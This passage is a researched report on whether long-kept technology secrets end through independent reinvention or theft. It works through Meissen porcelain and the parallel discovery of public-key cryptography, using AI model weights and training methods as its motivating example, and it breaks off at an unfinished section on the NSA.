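# Independent reinvention and theft as endings of long-held technology secrets

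## The claim and the ways a technology secret can end

A technology secret is knowledge of how to make or do something that its holder keeps from rivals who want it. Workshops in Renaissance Venice kept such secrets, as did wartime nuclear laboratories in the United States, and AI companies now keep secret some of their training methods. One claim is that secrets that lasted for years or decades usually ended because a rival worked them out independently, and less often because somebody stole them. Porcelain, cryptography, nuclear weapons and recent AI models all provide cases for testing this claim.

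People who think about AI care about the answer because small leads may become very important. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that if change runs ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that lets its holder overcome all rivals combined.

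### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that reinvention ends most long-held technology secrets. A representative list of such secrets would refute it if more of them had ended through theft than through reinvention. The weak form is that reinvention ends secrets even where theft fails, because a capable rival will still develop the technology on its own.

Arvin Quist wrote *Security Classification of Information* (1993), a handbook on government secrecy, while he was classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee. His chapter on how long classification should last comes close to making the weak form of the claim true by definition. Quist writes that if security works as planned, the lead from secrecy lasts as long as an adversary needs to discover the information independently, unless the holder releases it first.

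The difference between the weak and strong forms matters to anyone guarding an AI lead. Suppose a company has found a better training method that rivals would need five years to find on their own and spies would need one year to steal. The weak form holds, since the secret cannot last beyond five years. The strong form fails, and good security would keep the secret for four more years. If the two numbers were swapped, rivals would find the method after one year however well it was guarded. Security could not extend the lead beyond that year, and the company could stay ahead only by finding the next method.

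The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of outside scientists advising the Pentagon, leaned toward this second picture. Its task force on secrecy warned that any lead gained by hiding research would be temporary unless each advance was followed by another. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a reason to doubt the strong form in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought a secret protected by people's integrity is never as safe as one protected by the difficulty of the discovery. If so, someone would usually give a secret away before rivals solved the problem, and theft would come before reinvention. Neither the board nor Wiener counted cases.

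### Five endings

A secret ends by theft when a rival gets the private information against the holder's will, through spies, hacking or staff who leave with it. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act has a similar concept, "improper means", which includes bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy, according to a summary by the law firm FisherBroyles (2024). The standard example of theft is the Soviet Union, which learned of American wartime work on nuclear weapons very rapidly despite the work's very high classification, according to the Defense Science Board.

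Accidental leaks should be counted with theft, even when nobody tried to steal anything, because the knowledge came from the holder, who did not choose to share it. Quist reasons that the chance of a leak reaching an adversary grows in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. For overheard conversation, it seems to grow with the square of that number, since more people means more pairs who talk. His formula suggests that talk between project workers in insecure places was a major source of leaks.

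Reverse engineering means working out a method by examining the product itself. IPWatchdog's *The Art of Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes a locksmith named Fanberg, who asked other locksmiths for the key-code correlations they had recorded over the years, compiled them into a manual and sold it. The Chicago Lock Company sued and lost. The court held that the company had exposed its locks to this kind of analysis by selling them. Training a model on the answers of a competitor's model is close to what the locksmiths did.

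A secret can end when its holder voluntarily discloses it. In 1946 the United States decided to release its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers. The Defense Science Board credited that decision with greatly increasing the American lead in both fields, although it had no comparison case in which the research stayed secret.

The claim centres on secrets that end through independent reinvention, when a rival reaches the same result without the holder's private information. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it classified. The method lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that researchers at Stanford found it independently in 1976.

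A secret can also be lost when its holders die. The Byzantine Empire used an incendiary weapon called Greek fire, and nobody today knows the exact recipe. No rival gains the secret through this kind of loss, so it doesn't count toward either reinvention or theft. A secret can also become obsolete. Quist notes an estimate that information in some fast-moving areas of conventional weaponry goes out of date in about five years, after which a rival may never bother to learn it.

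### Why real endings mix them

A rival rarely starts from nothing. It may have an existence proof, meaning it knows that somebody else has succeeded but not how. Wiener compared this to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about a message is that it is not gibberish. He wrote that a scientist who attacks a problem that certainly has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." Wiener did not measure this, and the figure is best read as emphasis. Still, an existence proof plausibly helps by removing the fear that the whole search is futile, which makes it easier for a research team to keep going after failures and for a government to justify funding the work.

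Wiener thought the only secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that one could be built, and the United States gave that secret to everyone. He expected other countries to follow within a few years, by a route he called "quasi-independent". The Defense Science Board was even more pessimistic. It thought nobody had ever kept a discovery of that importance secret, and one of its two examples was the fact that an atomic bomb can work.

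Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes a similar "four minute mile" effect among AI companies, named after the running barrier. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put a lot of effort into reimplementing it. The essay also lists gossip between researchers, staff who change employers and reconstruction from public information as ways know-how could spread. A laboratory could benefit from all of these at once. If a new employee mentions which of two approaches worked, and colleagues then spend six months making it work again, the secret has ended mostly through reinvention and only slightly through theft.

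Reinvention can also happen with no hint at all. Wiener recalled that during the Second World War an integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to make the result available to all of them, which delayed the work by six months to a year and probably more. A shared problem can thus lead separate groups to the same mathematics, but this case is weaker evidence about rivals because all three projects belonged to the same country's war effort.

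### An idea, a skill or a thing

How a secret can end depends on what kind of secret it is. The physicist Louis Ridenour distinguished two kinds before a Senate committee in February 1946, and Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* includes his example. If he thinks of a number, nobody can find it out unless he tells them, but others can work out how much uranium a bomb needs even if he keeps what he knows to himself. Military plans are secrets of the first kind, and facts of nature are secrets of the second. The claim concerns only the second kind, because only those secrets can end through reinvention.

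In 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testified that its supposed secrets fell into different classes. Some were established scientific facts that had never been secret. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, which other nations could also solve if they spent the money, labour and time. The largest class was the skill of American workers and managers, which Groves did not think any other nation would acquire quickly.

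A slightly different division, into ideas, skills and things, works better for tracing how secrets end. An idea that fits in a sentence is vulnerable to both theft and independent reinvention. Ridenour observed that compact secrets are easy to steal and transmit. If the idea is about nature or mathematics, others can also discover it themselves. Public-key cryptography is close to being this kind of secret.

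A skill is harder to take because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and documents do not fully convey. A thief with the papers may still be unable to do the work, while a worker who leaves takes the skill along. Wiener mentions that the Venetian state ordered the assassination of emigrant artisans to protect its monopoly in certain crafts, a policy that makes sense only if the artisans themselves held the secret.

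The third kind of secret is a physical thing or a file, such as a seed, a silkworm egg, or the weights of an AI model, which are the learned numbers that make the model work. Whoever has the weights can run the model. A rival cannot work out the exact weights by reasoning, just as it could not work out Ridenour's privately chosen number, so it has to steal the file or train a different model that does the same job. A leading AI company therefore holds several kinds of secrets, which may end at different times. Thieves might take the weights in an afternoon without gaining the staff's skill at training the next model.

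### Rules for a fair count

In this report, a secret ends when a rival has it, whether or not the public does. Quist's chapter *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government* applies the same test to government information, advising officials to ask whether adversaries already have it or could readily get it without espionage. Even after a leak, he writes, information may stay classified if the leak was isolated and probably never reached an adversary. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, in the text available from WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, more than one person can be entitled to protection for the same information. Two companies may therefore each know a process and keep it from everyone else. By this report's definition, the first company's secret ended once the second had the process.

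Sometimes a group holds the secret. In 1960 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information about separating isotopes by gas centrifuge. Such a secret ends when a state outside the group learns it.

The test for independence can come from trade secret law. Weber and Lee (2025), in *Trade Secrets 2025*, explain that US law gives the owner of a trade secret no claim against an independent developer, in part because that developer acquired nothing from the owner or from anyone with an obligation to the owner. US law also permits reverse engineering. A historical count has to separate reverse engineering from independent reinvention, because only reverse engineering requires access to the product. A holder can prevent reverse engineering by never letting the product out of the building, but can't prevent reinvention that way.

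In borderline cases, a rival that knew only that the technology was possible still counts as a reinventor, with a note that it knew this. A rival that used stolen documents counts as a thief even if it then did years of its own work, unless the evidence shows that it had already reached the result. Only the first ending counts, so a theft after a rival's reinvention does not change the classification.

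The relevant length is the exclusive period, which runs from the first holder's success until a rival has the same knowledge. In public-key cryptography, this period was much shorter than the time the work stayed officially secret. Pessimists Archive dates the British declassification to 1997, two decades after the Stanford work. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) recounts that academic mathematicians had long since published their own independent discoveries by then. Measuring to 1997 would add 21 years during which GCHQ's knowledge was not exclusive.

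The opposite error is harder to avoid, because a rival may make the same discovery and keep it secret. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that outsiders still do not know whether the NSA, the American counterpart of GCHQ, developed public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British or the press. A documented exclusive period is therefore usually an upper limit on the real one. It also overstates what secrecy achieved, since Quist counts lead time only beyond the time information would normally take to spread without classification.

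### Who has asked how long secrets last

The best-known estimate comes from a Defense Science Board task force that included the weapons physicist Edward Teller. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on vital information staying secret for more than one year. The board itself called the estimate a guess and presented no set of cases. It listed independent discovery, clandestine disclosure and "other means" as the ways rivals learn secrets, but did not estimate the share of each. The strong form of the claim is about those shares.

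Others disagreed about how long secrets can last. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, said in 1948 that the belief that no secret can be kept for long "flies in the face of the facts". He cited a method of detecting submarines that the United States had kept secret through years of work. Quist notes that some nuclear information had stayed classified for more than 40 years. That figure measures how long the government restricted the information, and under the counting rules above, a restriction can continue long after rivals learn the secret.

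In online discussions in 2019, writers on AI risk again asked whether governments or companies had done better at keeping powerful technology secrets, and how often one organisation gets three or more years ahead of its competitors. The replies were mostly first impressions and single examples, and people disputed whether some of the examples were technological leads at all. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a follow-up to the argument about small leads, calls leads of 0.3 to 3 years "reasonably common today". It also says there is a reasonable chance that a project could maintain such a lead for a few years, but describes the question of how long leads last as messy. The examples people remember also tend to be secrets that lasted, rather than ones stolen in the first year.

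## Hard-paste porcelain: reinvented at Meissen, then carried off by its workers

Chinese potters were making hard-paste porcelain by about the 8th century. Europeans imported it for hundreds of years without being able to make it. In about 1708 a small group in Saxony, in eastern Germany, worked out a method, and the Saxon ruler opened a factory for it at Meissen in 1710. Within ten years, workers from Meissen had taken the method to Vienna. Porcelain therefore allows a comparison between a secret that a rival reinvented and one that employees carried away.

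### What a potter had to know

Potters make hard-paste porcelain by firing a white clay called kaolin with a flux, an ingredient that melts in the kiln, at around 1400 °C. The kaolin stays solid at that temperature, so the piece keeps its shape while the flux turns to glass around the clay. In China the flux was petuntse, a crushed rock that contains the mineral feldspar. The solid part gives the finished piece its strength, and the glassy part lets light through.

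In *The First Letter* (1712), the French Jesuit d'Entrecolles reported how potters mixed kaolin and petuntse at Jingdezhen, the city that made most of China's export porcelain. They used equal parts for the best ware, four parts kaolin to six parts petuntse for medium ware, and one part to three for the cheapest.

A finished cup reveals very little of this. Firing destroys the original clay and rock, and chemists around 1700 could not identify the minerals used from the fused material. Buyers could see only that porcelain was white, hard and translucent, which suggested a kind of glass, and many European imitators worked on that assumption. The Medici workshop in Florence in the 1570s and 1580s and French factories a century later made "soft-paste" porcelain from glassy mixtures, but none of it matched the Chinese material. Porcelain could therefore travel the world with little risk of reverse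 engineering, unlike the locks that locksmiths could take apart to learn their codes.

Samples of the raw ingredients weren't enough to reveal the technique either. UMAG's *European Porcelain*, from the University of Hong Kong's museum, recounts that Portuguese traders brought kaolin home and learned that it was essential, yet Europeans did not know the technique until 1708. A rich merchant told d'Entrecolles a different story, in which some Europeans bought petuntse, took it home without any kaolin, and failed to make porcelain. The merchant laughed that they had wanted a body whose flesh would hold up without bones. Both stories could be true of different voyages. In either case, the buyers had one ingredient and didn't understand why they needed two.

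### How Saxony found a method

Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus was a Saxon nobleman and mathematician who built large mirrors and lenses to focus sunlight. With them he may have reached 2000 °C, which let him test how clays and minerals behaved at temperatures above those of a potter's kiln. Heimann (2025), in *The German Polymath Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus*, reconstructs this work from letters and archives and argues that Tschirnhaus, rather than his better-known assistant Johann Friedrich Böttger, invented European porcelain.

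In February 1694 Tschirnhaus wrote to the philosopher Leibniz that he had spent the winter experimenting with his lens and that all his porcelain samples had succeeded. He added that he needed no salts. French factories depended on salts to melt their glassy mixtures, so he was already moving away from the usual European approach. Nobody knows what his early samples contained. Heimann thinks they were white stoneware or, at best, a glassy forerunner of porcelain.

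Three years later Tschirnhaus published the idea behind his method. Flint and chalk are each very hard to melt, but they melt easily when mixed in the right proportions, an effect chemists now call eutectic melting. He found that white clay from Colditz, in Saxony, would not melt even under his lens. When he added a little alabaster, limestone or chalk, the mixture became dense, hard and translucent. Heimann takes this as proof that Tschirnhaus understood that making porcelain requires melting only part of the material, whereas a glassmaker would try to melt all of it.

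The lens could heat only a tiny area, so making a cup required a hotter kiln. Tschirnhaus sent samples to a glassworks and worried that its fire would be too weak. In 1701 he visited the potteries at Delft, in the Netherlands, and Heimann credits that trip with helping him get efficient high-temperature kilns built in Saxony.

Böttger, an apprentice pharmacist who claimed he could make gold, arrived in Saxony in the same year. The Saxon ruler, Augustus the Strong, had him kidnapped and brought to Dresden. Tschirnhaus took over as his guard in 1704. Böttger tried to make gold in the new furnaces, which were so hot that his crucibles cracked or partly melted. In May 1706 the two men and a mining official, Gottfried Pabst von Ohain, developed a tougher clay mixture for the crucibles. The mixture produced an attractive red stoneware, which they sold as cups at the Leipzig trade fair. The Metropolitan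 Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century* also describes this stoneware as a step toward porcelain.

A laboratory record from 15 January 1708 lists seven firing experiments with different mixtures. The writer judged the last four samples perfectly white and translucent. They contained about 88 to 90 percent Colditz clay and the rest alabaster. In July, Pabst von Ohain had a purer white clay delivered from the mountains near Aue, and that summer Tschirnhaus shaped and fired a porcelain cup from a new mixture. Tschirnhaus died in October. The following March, Böttger wrote to Augustus that he himself had invented porcelain.

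Historians still argue over who deserves credit for the reinvention. Adamson, in *The American Arcanum*, credits both Tschirnhaus and Böttger and dates their success to 1709. Zumbulyadis (2010), in *Bottger's eureka!*, also credits their laboratory assistants and kiln builders. The dispute does not affect the classification as independent reinvention, since all of these people worked for the same ruler. Heimann suspects that Böttger stole Tschirnhaus's papers, but that theft would have moved knowledge only within Saxony, not from China.

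The dispute affects how difficult the reinvention looks. American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* says it took only two years from when Augustus assigned Böttger to the problem. It attributes the speed to the right people and to nearby kaolin that Tschirnhaus already knew about. If the count starts with the letter to Leibniz, the work took about 14 years, although Tschirnhaus set it aside for part of that time to earn money.

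### How independent the Saxons were

The Saxons knew from Chinese cups imported to Europe that porcelain could be made and what it should look like. Tschirnhaus had also studied failed European attempts. In 1676 he learned about a Milanese collector's experiments with solar mirrors, and in 1701 he bought pieces at the Saint-Cloud factory near Paris. The pieces later cracked by themselves, and he blamed the salt in them.

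The letters of d'Entrecolles, the obvious route for a leak, came too late. The first is dated September 1712, four years after Tschirnhaus's cup. According to 余's *殷弘緒書簡所見陶瓷樣式及相關問題*, a study of the letters from Taiwan's National Palace Museum, it appeared in print in 1717, when Meissen was the only works in Europe that could make hard-paste porcelain. The *Antique Chinese and Japanese Porcelain collector's help and info page* describes his letters as the first detailed accounts of porcelain manufacture to reach the West. A traveller could still have passed on something in an unrecorded conversation.

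The Saxon recipe is better evidence of independence than the dates. Pabst von Ohain recorded it as nine parts Colditz clay, nine parts of the white clay from near Aue, and three parts alabaster, with no feldspar rock. Anyone with information from Jingdezhen would have looked for a rock like petuntse, but the Saxons used the kind of flux that Tschirnhaus had tested under his lens. Meissen replaced the alabaster with limestone from 1710 and adopted a local feldspar-rich rock only in about 1720. That last change came three years after d'Entrecolles's letter appeared, so the letter may have prompted it, but Meissen had by then been in business for a decade.

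Meissen therefore counts as an independent reinvention by a rival that knew porcelain could be made. D'Entrecolles learned the two main ingredients and their proportions by visiting workshops, questioning Christian converts who worked in them, and checking their answers in Chinese books. If another visitor had done the same and published in 1705, though, Europe would probably have learned the method from China instead. The secret had lasted partly because few Europeans who wanted it ever reached the people who knew it.

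Whether his inquiry was theft is debatable. Atlas Obscura's *One of the Earliest Industrial Spies Was a French Missionary* portrays him as leaving France with an assignment to learn the method. D'Entrecolles wrote that he went to Jingdezhen to care for his converts and that the visits gave him a chance to learn, though he also hoped his description would be useful in Europe. The mandarin who governed the city was his friend, and the letter contains no sign that anyone had forbidden the workers to talk about the two basic ingredients. They were more guarded about some decorations. In his second letter, of 1722, he corrected his earlier account of a red glaze and admitted that he could not get the exact quantities because the workers kept them secret.

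### What the letters were worth

France had the letters first but gained little from them for decades. The French scientist Réaumur published a paper on the true materials of Chinese porcelain in 1727. The royal factory at Sèvres had no source of kaolin, the clay it needed, and made only soft paste until prospectors found some near Limoges. It began making hard paste as well in about 1770.

William Cookworthy, an apothecary in Plymouth, made more use of the Jesuit's account, which he knew from a popular book on China by Jean-Baptiste Du Halde. By the late 1740s he had found kaolin and a suitable feldspar-bearing rock in Cornwall. He patented his porcelain in 1768.

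Cookworthy's notes show that he drew on d'Entrecolles's letters. He used the Chinese names for kaolin and petuntse, and he mentioned that the Chinese could use a soapy rock in place of kaolin. D'Entrecolles had described that substitute in his second letter and suggested that Europeans without kaolin might try it. Cookworthy therefore started out knowing which two materials to combine, which the Medici had failed to work out, so he was not an independent inventor in the way Tschirnhaus was.

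He still took about 20 years to go from finding the materials to obtaining the patent. He worked on porcelain only part time while running a business, so this is a poor measure of the difficulty, but it does suggest how much remained to be done after he had read the letters. He had to find local minerals that behaved like the Chinese ones, adjust the mixture and learn to fire it without losing too many pieces.

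### The Meissen secret walks out

Augustus guarded his new secret by controlling people, much as Venice tried to do with its Murano glassmakers. The factory was in a castle above the town. Böttger was not freed until 1714, and even then he was not allowed to leave Saxony. But these precautions could not cover everyone who prepared the clay and tended the kilns.

Claude du Paquier, an official at the imperial court in Vienna, founded a rival factory in 1718. He had already recruited Christoph Conrad Hunger, a gilder and enamel painter who had worked at Meissen. Hunger claimed to know how to make porcelain, but his knowledge of decoration was not enough, and he failed. In early 1719 du Paquier brought in Samuel Stölzel, a Meissen kiln master who had prepared and fired the material himself, and Vienna then began to produce true porcelain.

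Stölzel returned to Meissen in 1720 and brought with him Johann Gregor Höroldt, a painter from the Vienna works. Höroldt led the development of the enamel colours that made Meissen famous in the 1720s. The movement of workers that had ended Meissen's monopoly also helped it stay ahead in quality.

Hunger went on to Venice, where another porcelain factory opened in 1720. In the 1740s the Russian court hired him to set up porcelain production in Russia, and he failed again. Dmitry Vinogradov, a Russian chemist whom the court had assigned to work with him, then developed a porcelain through his own experiments. Heimann dates the St Petersburg factory's start to 1747. If Russia's success came mainly from Vinogradov's experiments, the court gained little more than some hints from hiring a man from Meissen.

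Joseph Jakob Ringler was a far more useful recruit. He learned about porcelain and its kilns at the Vienna works, and from about 1750 he helped establish or improve production at Höchst, Strasbourg, Nymphenburg and Ludwigsburg. Specialists like him could sell the same knowledge to one court after another, and each new factory trained more people who could leave. Even after one successful theft, however, the method spread slowly at first. Apart from the short-lived works in Venice, Meissen and Vienna had almost no competition in hard-paste porcelain for about a quarter of a century.

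People who knew the secret had good reasons to sell it. Heimann reports that Augustus's promised payments to Tschirnhaus came very late or not at all, that Tschirnhaus died practically insolvent, and that his children never received the estate they were promised. Böttger tried to escape several times. Kiln workers could see how Saxony treated the two men who had developed its porcelain, and princes elsewhere would pay well for someone who could make it.

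The first Meissen secret thus ended through theft, broadly defined to include staff leaving with what they know. Without defectors it would probably have lasted longer. Besides Vinogradov, the glassmaker Gotthelf Greiner is usually credited with working out hard-paste porcelain independently, with his cousin, in the German region of Thuringia. They used a slightly different composition and were in production by the 1760s. These cases suggest that reinvention might have taken 40 or 50 years, whereas theft took ten. The gap is probably exaggerated, because a prince who could hire a man from Meissen or Vienna had less reason to pay for years of experiments.

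### Korea and Japan had it first

Two of China's neighbours were making porcelain long before Saxony first did in 1708. Korean potters were producing it by the 14th century, but it is hard to say how much they learned from Chinese potters and how much they worked out from imported pieces. This first ending of the Chinese secret therefore cannot safely be classed as either reinvention or theft.

The Japanese case is clearer. Japanese armies that invaded Korea between 1592 and 1598 took many potters back to Japan. These captives and their techniques played a large part when porcelain-making began around Arita, in southern Japan, in the early 17th century. Popular accounts name one of them, Yi Sam-pyeong, as the founder. Historians now question that story because sources from his lifetime barely mention him and much of the story took shape in the 19th century. The broader role of Korean potters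 does not depend on whether he was the founder.

These potters were forced to leave and took their knowledge with them, but they could not make porcelain until someone found suitable stone in Japan. At nearby Hasami, potters first made stoneware and switched to porcelain only after they discovered the right materials. Japan still produced its first porcelain only about two decades after the invasions. Europeans, who had porcelain cups but no potters who knew how to make them, needed another century.

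If only the first ending counts, the Chinese secret had ended before Meissen, which ended the advantage that China and its neighbours had over Europe. That advantage is reasonable to measure, but a list that records porcelain only as "reinvented in 1708" leaves out Korea, where the route is uncertain, and Japan, where captured workers brought the technique.

### Why one secret lasted so much longer

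Europeans took about 133 years to reinvent hard-paste porcelain, counting from the Medici experiments that began in 1575. Counting from the first Chinese porcelain gives about a thousand years, but that is less fair because it includes centuries when hardly any European had seen porcelain, let alone tried to make it. Meissen's exclusive hold on the method lasted less than 11 years, from Tschirnhaus's cup in 1708 to Stölzel's arrival in Vienna in 1719.

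Distance explains much of this difference. A European prince who wanted a Jingdezhen potter would have had to find one, persuade him to move to Europe and talk to him through an interpreter. Du Paquier needed only to recruit a German-speaking worker from a neighbouring state. Meissen's workers were also closer to the European market than China's were, so they could more easily learn what their knowledge was worth.

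Porcelain workers in China also had a motive to leave. D'Entrecolles described many of those in Jingdezhen as poor. Some had once taken their materials to the coastal province of Fujian, hoping to profit from the European trade there, but they failed to make the same porcelain. The Kangxi emperor later brought workers, materials and equipment to Beijing. That attempt also failed, though d'Entrecolles suspected that politics might have played a part.

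Division of labour may be one reason. D'Entrecolles wrote that a piece passed through more than 20 people's hands before it reached the kiln, and he had heard that 70 people handled it in all. One worker might spend his life painting the coloured ring around the rim, and anyone who lured him away would have learned very little. Meissen in 1719 was a young factory that had grown out of a single laboratory, and a kiln master there could know enough of the process to start it again elsewhere.

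## Public-key cryptography: found in secret, then found again in public

Public-key cryptography doesn't require the kind of hands-on skill that Vienna needed from Stölzel to make porcelain. The first workable version fits on about a page, and a mathematician could have understood it the day they read it. Staff at GCHQ worked out the idea in secret from 1970 onward. Researchers at Stanford and MIT worked it out again between 1975 and 1977 and published it.

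### The problem of sharing a key

Older ciphers need a key, a secret number or setting that both sides use to scramble and unscramble messages. The two sides can't send the key over the line they want to protect, because an eavesdropper would copy it, so somebody has to deliver it another way. A group of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if every pair has its own.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, James Ellis recalls that managing large amounts of secret key material was a problem for the armed forces in the 1960s. Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, was the first to see a way around it. Before his discovery, he says, everyone thought the problem had no solution. If the sender and recipient share no secret, the recipient seems to be in the same position as an eavesdropper, so it is hard to see how one could read a message that the other could not.

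Public-key cryptography gets around this by letting the recipient create two matching keys. He publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, and keeps the other private to decrypt it. This works only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a reasonable time, so the method needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse.

### RSA with small numbers

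The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. The recipient starts with two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. He subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. He picks a public exponent that shares no factor with 20, such as 3. His private exponent is 7, because 3 times 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.

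He publishes 33 and 3. Someone who wants to send him the message "4" raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides that by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 can break this example by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and repeating the recipient's steps. Real users choose primes hundreds of digits long. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

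### How GCHQ found it

Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, thinks GCHQ probably asked Ellis to look into the key problem because of his reputation for broad knowledge and unorthodox ideas. His clue came from a Bell Telephone report of October 1944. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient would know exactly what he had added and could subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but the two sides needed no shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

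Ellis wondered whether ordinary written messages could work the same way. The question came to him in bed one night, and he says he proved it was possible in only a few minutes. His proof, in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, dated January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own, including the eavesdropper. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table, and gives the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The recipient can then use the third table to turn this entry into the message, but only with the random number he started with. If the first table is long and jumbled enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards to find that number.

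Nobody could build such tables, since a message of 100 binary digits would need more entries than any machine could hold. Ellis admitted that this might make his argument look specious. He claimed only to have shown that the idea contained no contradiction, so a practical system might exist. GCHQ now had an existence proof but no practical method. Ellis left the search for one to others because he was weak in number theory.

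Clifford Cocks found a method almost four years later. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes how the recipient multiplies two primes and sends the product to the sender, who raises the message to the power of the product, divides by the product, and sends back the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 11 and the message is 4, the sender raises 4 to the power of 33 and divides by 33, which leaves 31, coincidentally the same number as in the earlier example. To decrypt it, the recipient works with each prime separately. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 11 leaves 4, and dividing 31 by 3 leaves 1. The only number from 1 to 32 that leaves both remainders is 4, the original message.

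Cocks's scheme is thus a version of RSA in which the public exponent is always the product of the primes, rather than chosen by the recipient. A small exponent like 3 makes encryption much faster, so RSA is somewhat better in practice. But Cocks's decryption, which uses the primes separately, is faster than the basic RSA procedure, and RSA users later adopted the same shortcut. Ellis calls the differences superficial, and mathematically they are, since both schemes rely on the difficulty of factoring.

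Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, took a different approach. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes his first scheme, which works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds his own lock and posts it back, the sender removes the first lock and posts it again, and the recipient removes the second. The box is never unlocked in transit, but each message requires three transmissions.

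He later thought of a simpler method that lets two people create a shared key in public. Suppose they agree openly on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power and sends 8. The other secretly picks 4, raises 2 to that power to get 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by 11. The powers 5³ and 8⁴ both leave a remainder of 4, so 4 becomes their key. When the numbers are large, an eavesdropper who sees everything they send has no known practical way to find the key.

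### How Stanford and MIT found it

Martin Hellman began studying cryptography openly at Stanford in about 1972. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), he recalls that most of his colleagues thought he was crazy to compete with the NSA, which had spent heavily on the subject for decades. They expected him to discover nothing new and warned that the government would classify anything good he found. Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle ignored similar advice and began working on cryptography independently.

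Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, found a partial solution. One person sends a huge number of small puzzles, each hiding a key and a label. The other solves one at random and replies with its label, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper sees the label but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, and on average has to solve half of them to find out. This makes eavesdropping laborious but not prohibitively so, and sending all those puzzles is cumbersome.

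In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie dates the discovery of the general idea to spring 1975. He and Hellman presented it at a computer conference in June 1976 but still had no practical way to carry it out. Their next paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, appeared that November and contained the shared-key method that Williamson had already thought of. In it, they acknowledged Merkle's partial solution. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman circulated RSA as an MIT technical memo in April 1977.

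### Whether anything leaked

The order of discovery is good evidence that the public researchers worked independently. GCHQ had Cocks's complete scheme in 1973. Anyone who had heard about it would have known to multiply two primes, but Diffie and Hellman went to the June 1976 conference without a practical method. The NSA could see this at the time. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the agency's history centre, describes an internal memo from October 1976 by Andrew Arenth, who worked on communications security. According to the memo, Ellis had written that July that the Stanford idea could work but that its inventors had little idea how to make it work. Diffie and Hellman found a way within weeks.

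The public researchers also found things that GCHQ had not. Merkle and Hellman built encryption schemes on the knapsack problem, which involves finding which items from a list add up to a given total. The schemes turned out to be weak, but Ellis concedes that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated them. Ellis also does not claim in his history that GCHQ invented digital signatures, which let a sender prove that a message is genuine. Diffie and Hellman introduced those in their November paper. The Stanford group probably lacked the clue that had helped Ellis, because the US government had promptly classified the wartime telephone idea, according to Schneier.

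If anything, information could have flowed from Stanford to GCHQ. Williamson did not write up the shared-key method until 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson 1976). By then Ellis had read the June conference paper, and the journal that published *New Directions* had received a manuscript on 3 June. A historian with only these dates might give Stanford priority for this method. Ellis says that Williamson had thought of it much earlier and that he, Ellis, had often described it inside GCHQ. There is little reason to doubt him, since the June paper contained no practical method to copy, but the earlier date depends on his memory.

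Diffie eventually heard about GCHQ's work. In 1982 he visited Ellis, took him to a pub in Cheltenham, and asked how he had invented non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography. Ellis replied that it was Diffie who had invented it. The public papers were at least four years old by then, so what Diffie had heard could not have been their source. Campbell reports that Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made a parallel discovery.

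GCHQ chose which papers to release and when, so whether its people had the idea first is open to question. Arenth's NSA memo, written more than 20 years before GCHQ had any public claim to defend, cites a top-secret 1974 paper by Williamson. This is fairly strong evidence of Williamson's early work. It also shows that the two agencies shared the secret, so they count as a single group of holders.

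Public-key cryptography is a clearer case of reinvention than porcelain because Diffie and Hellman, unlike the Saxons, had no proof that what they were attempting was possible. The NSA's reputation also gave them a reason to give up.

### The NSA's claim to have been first

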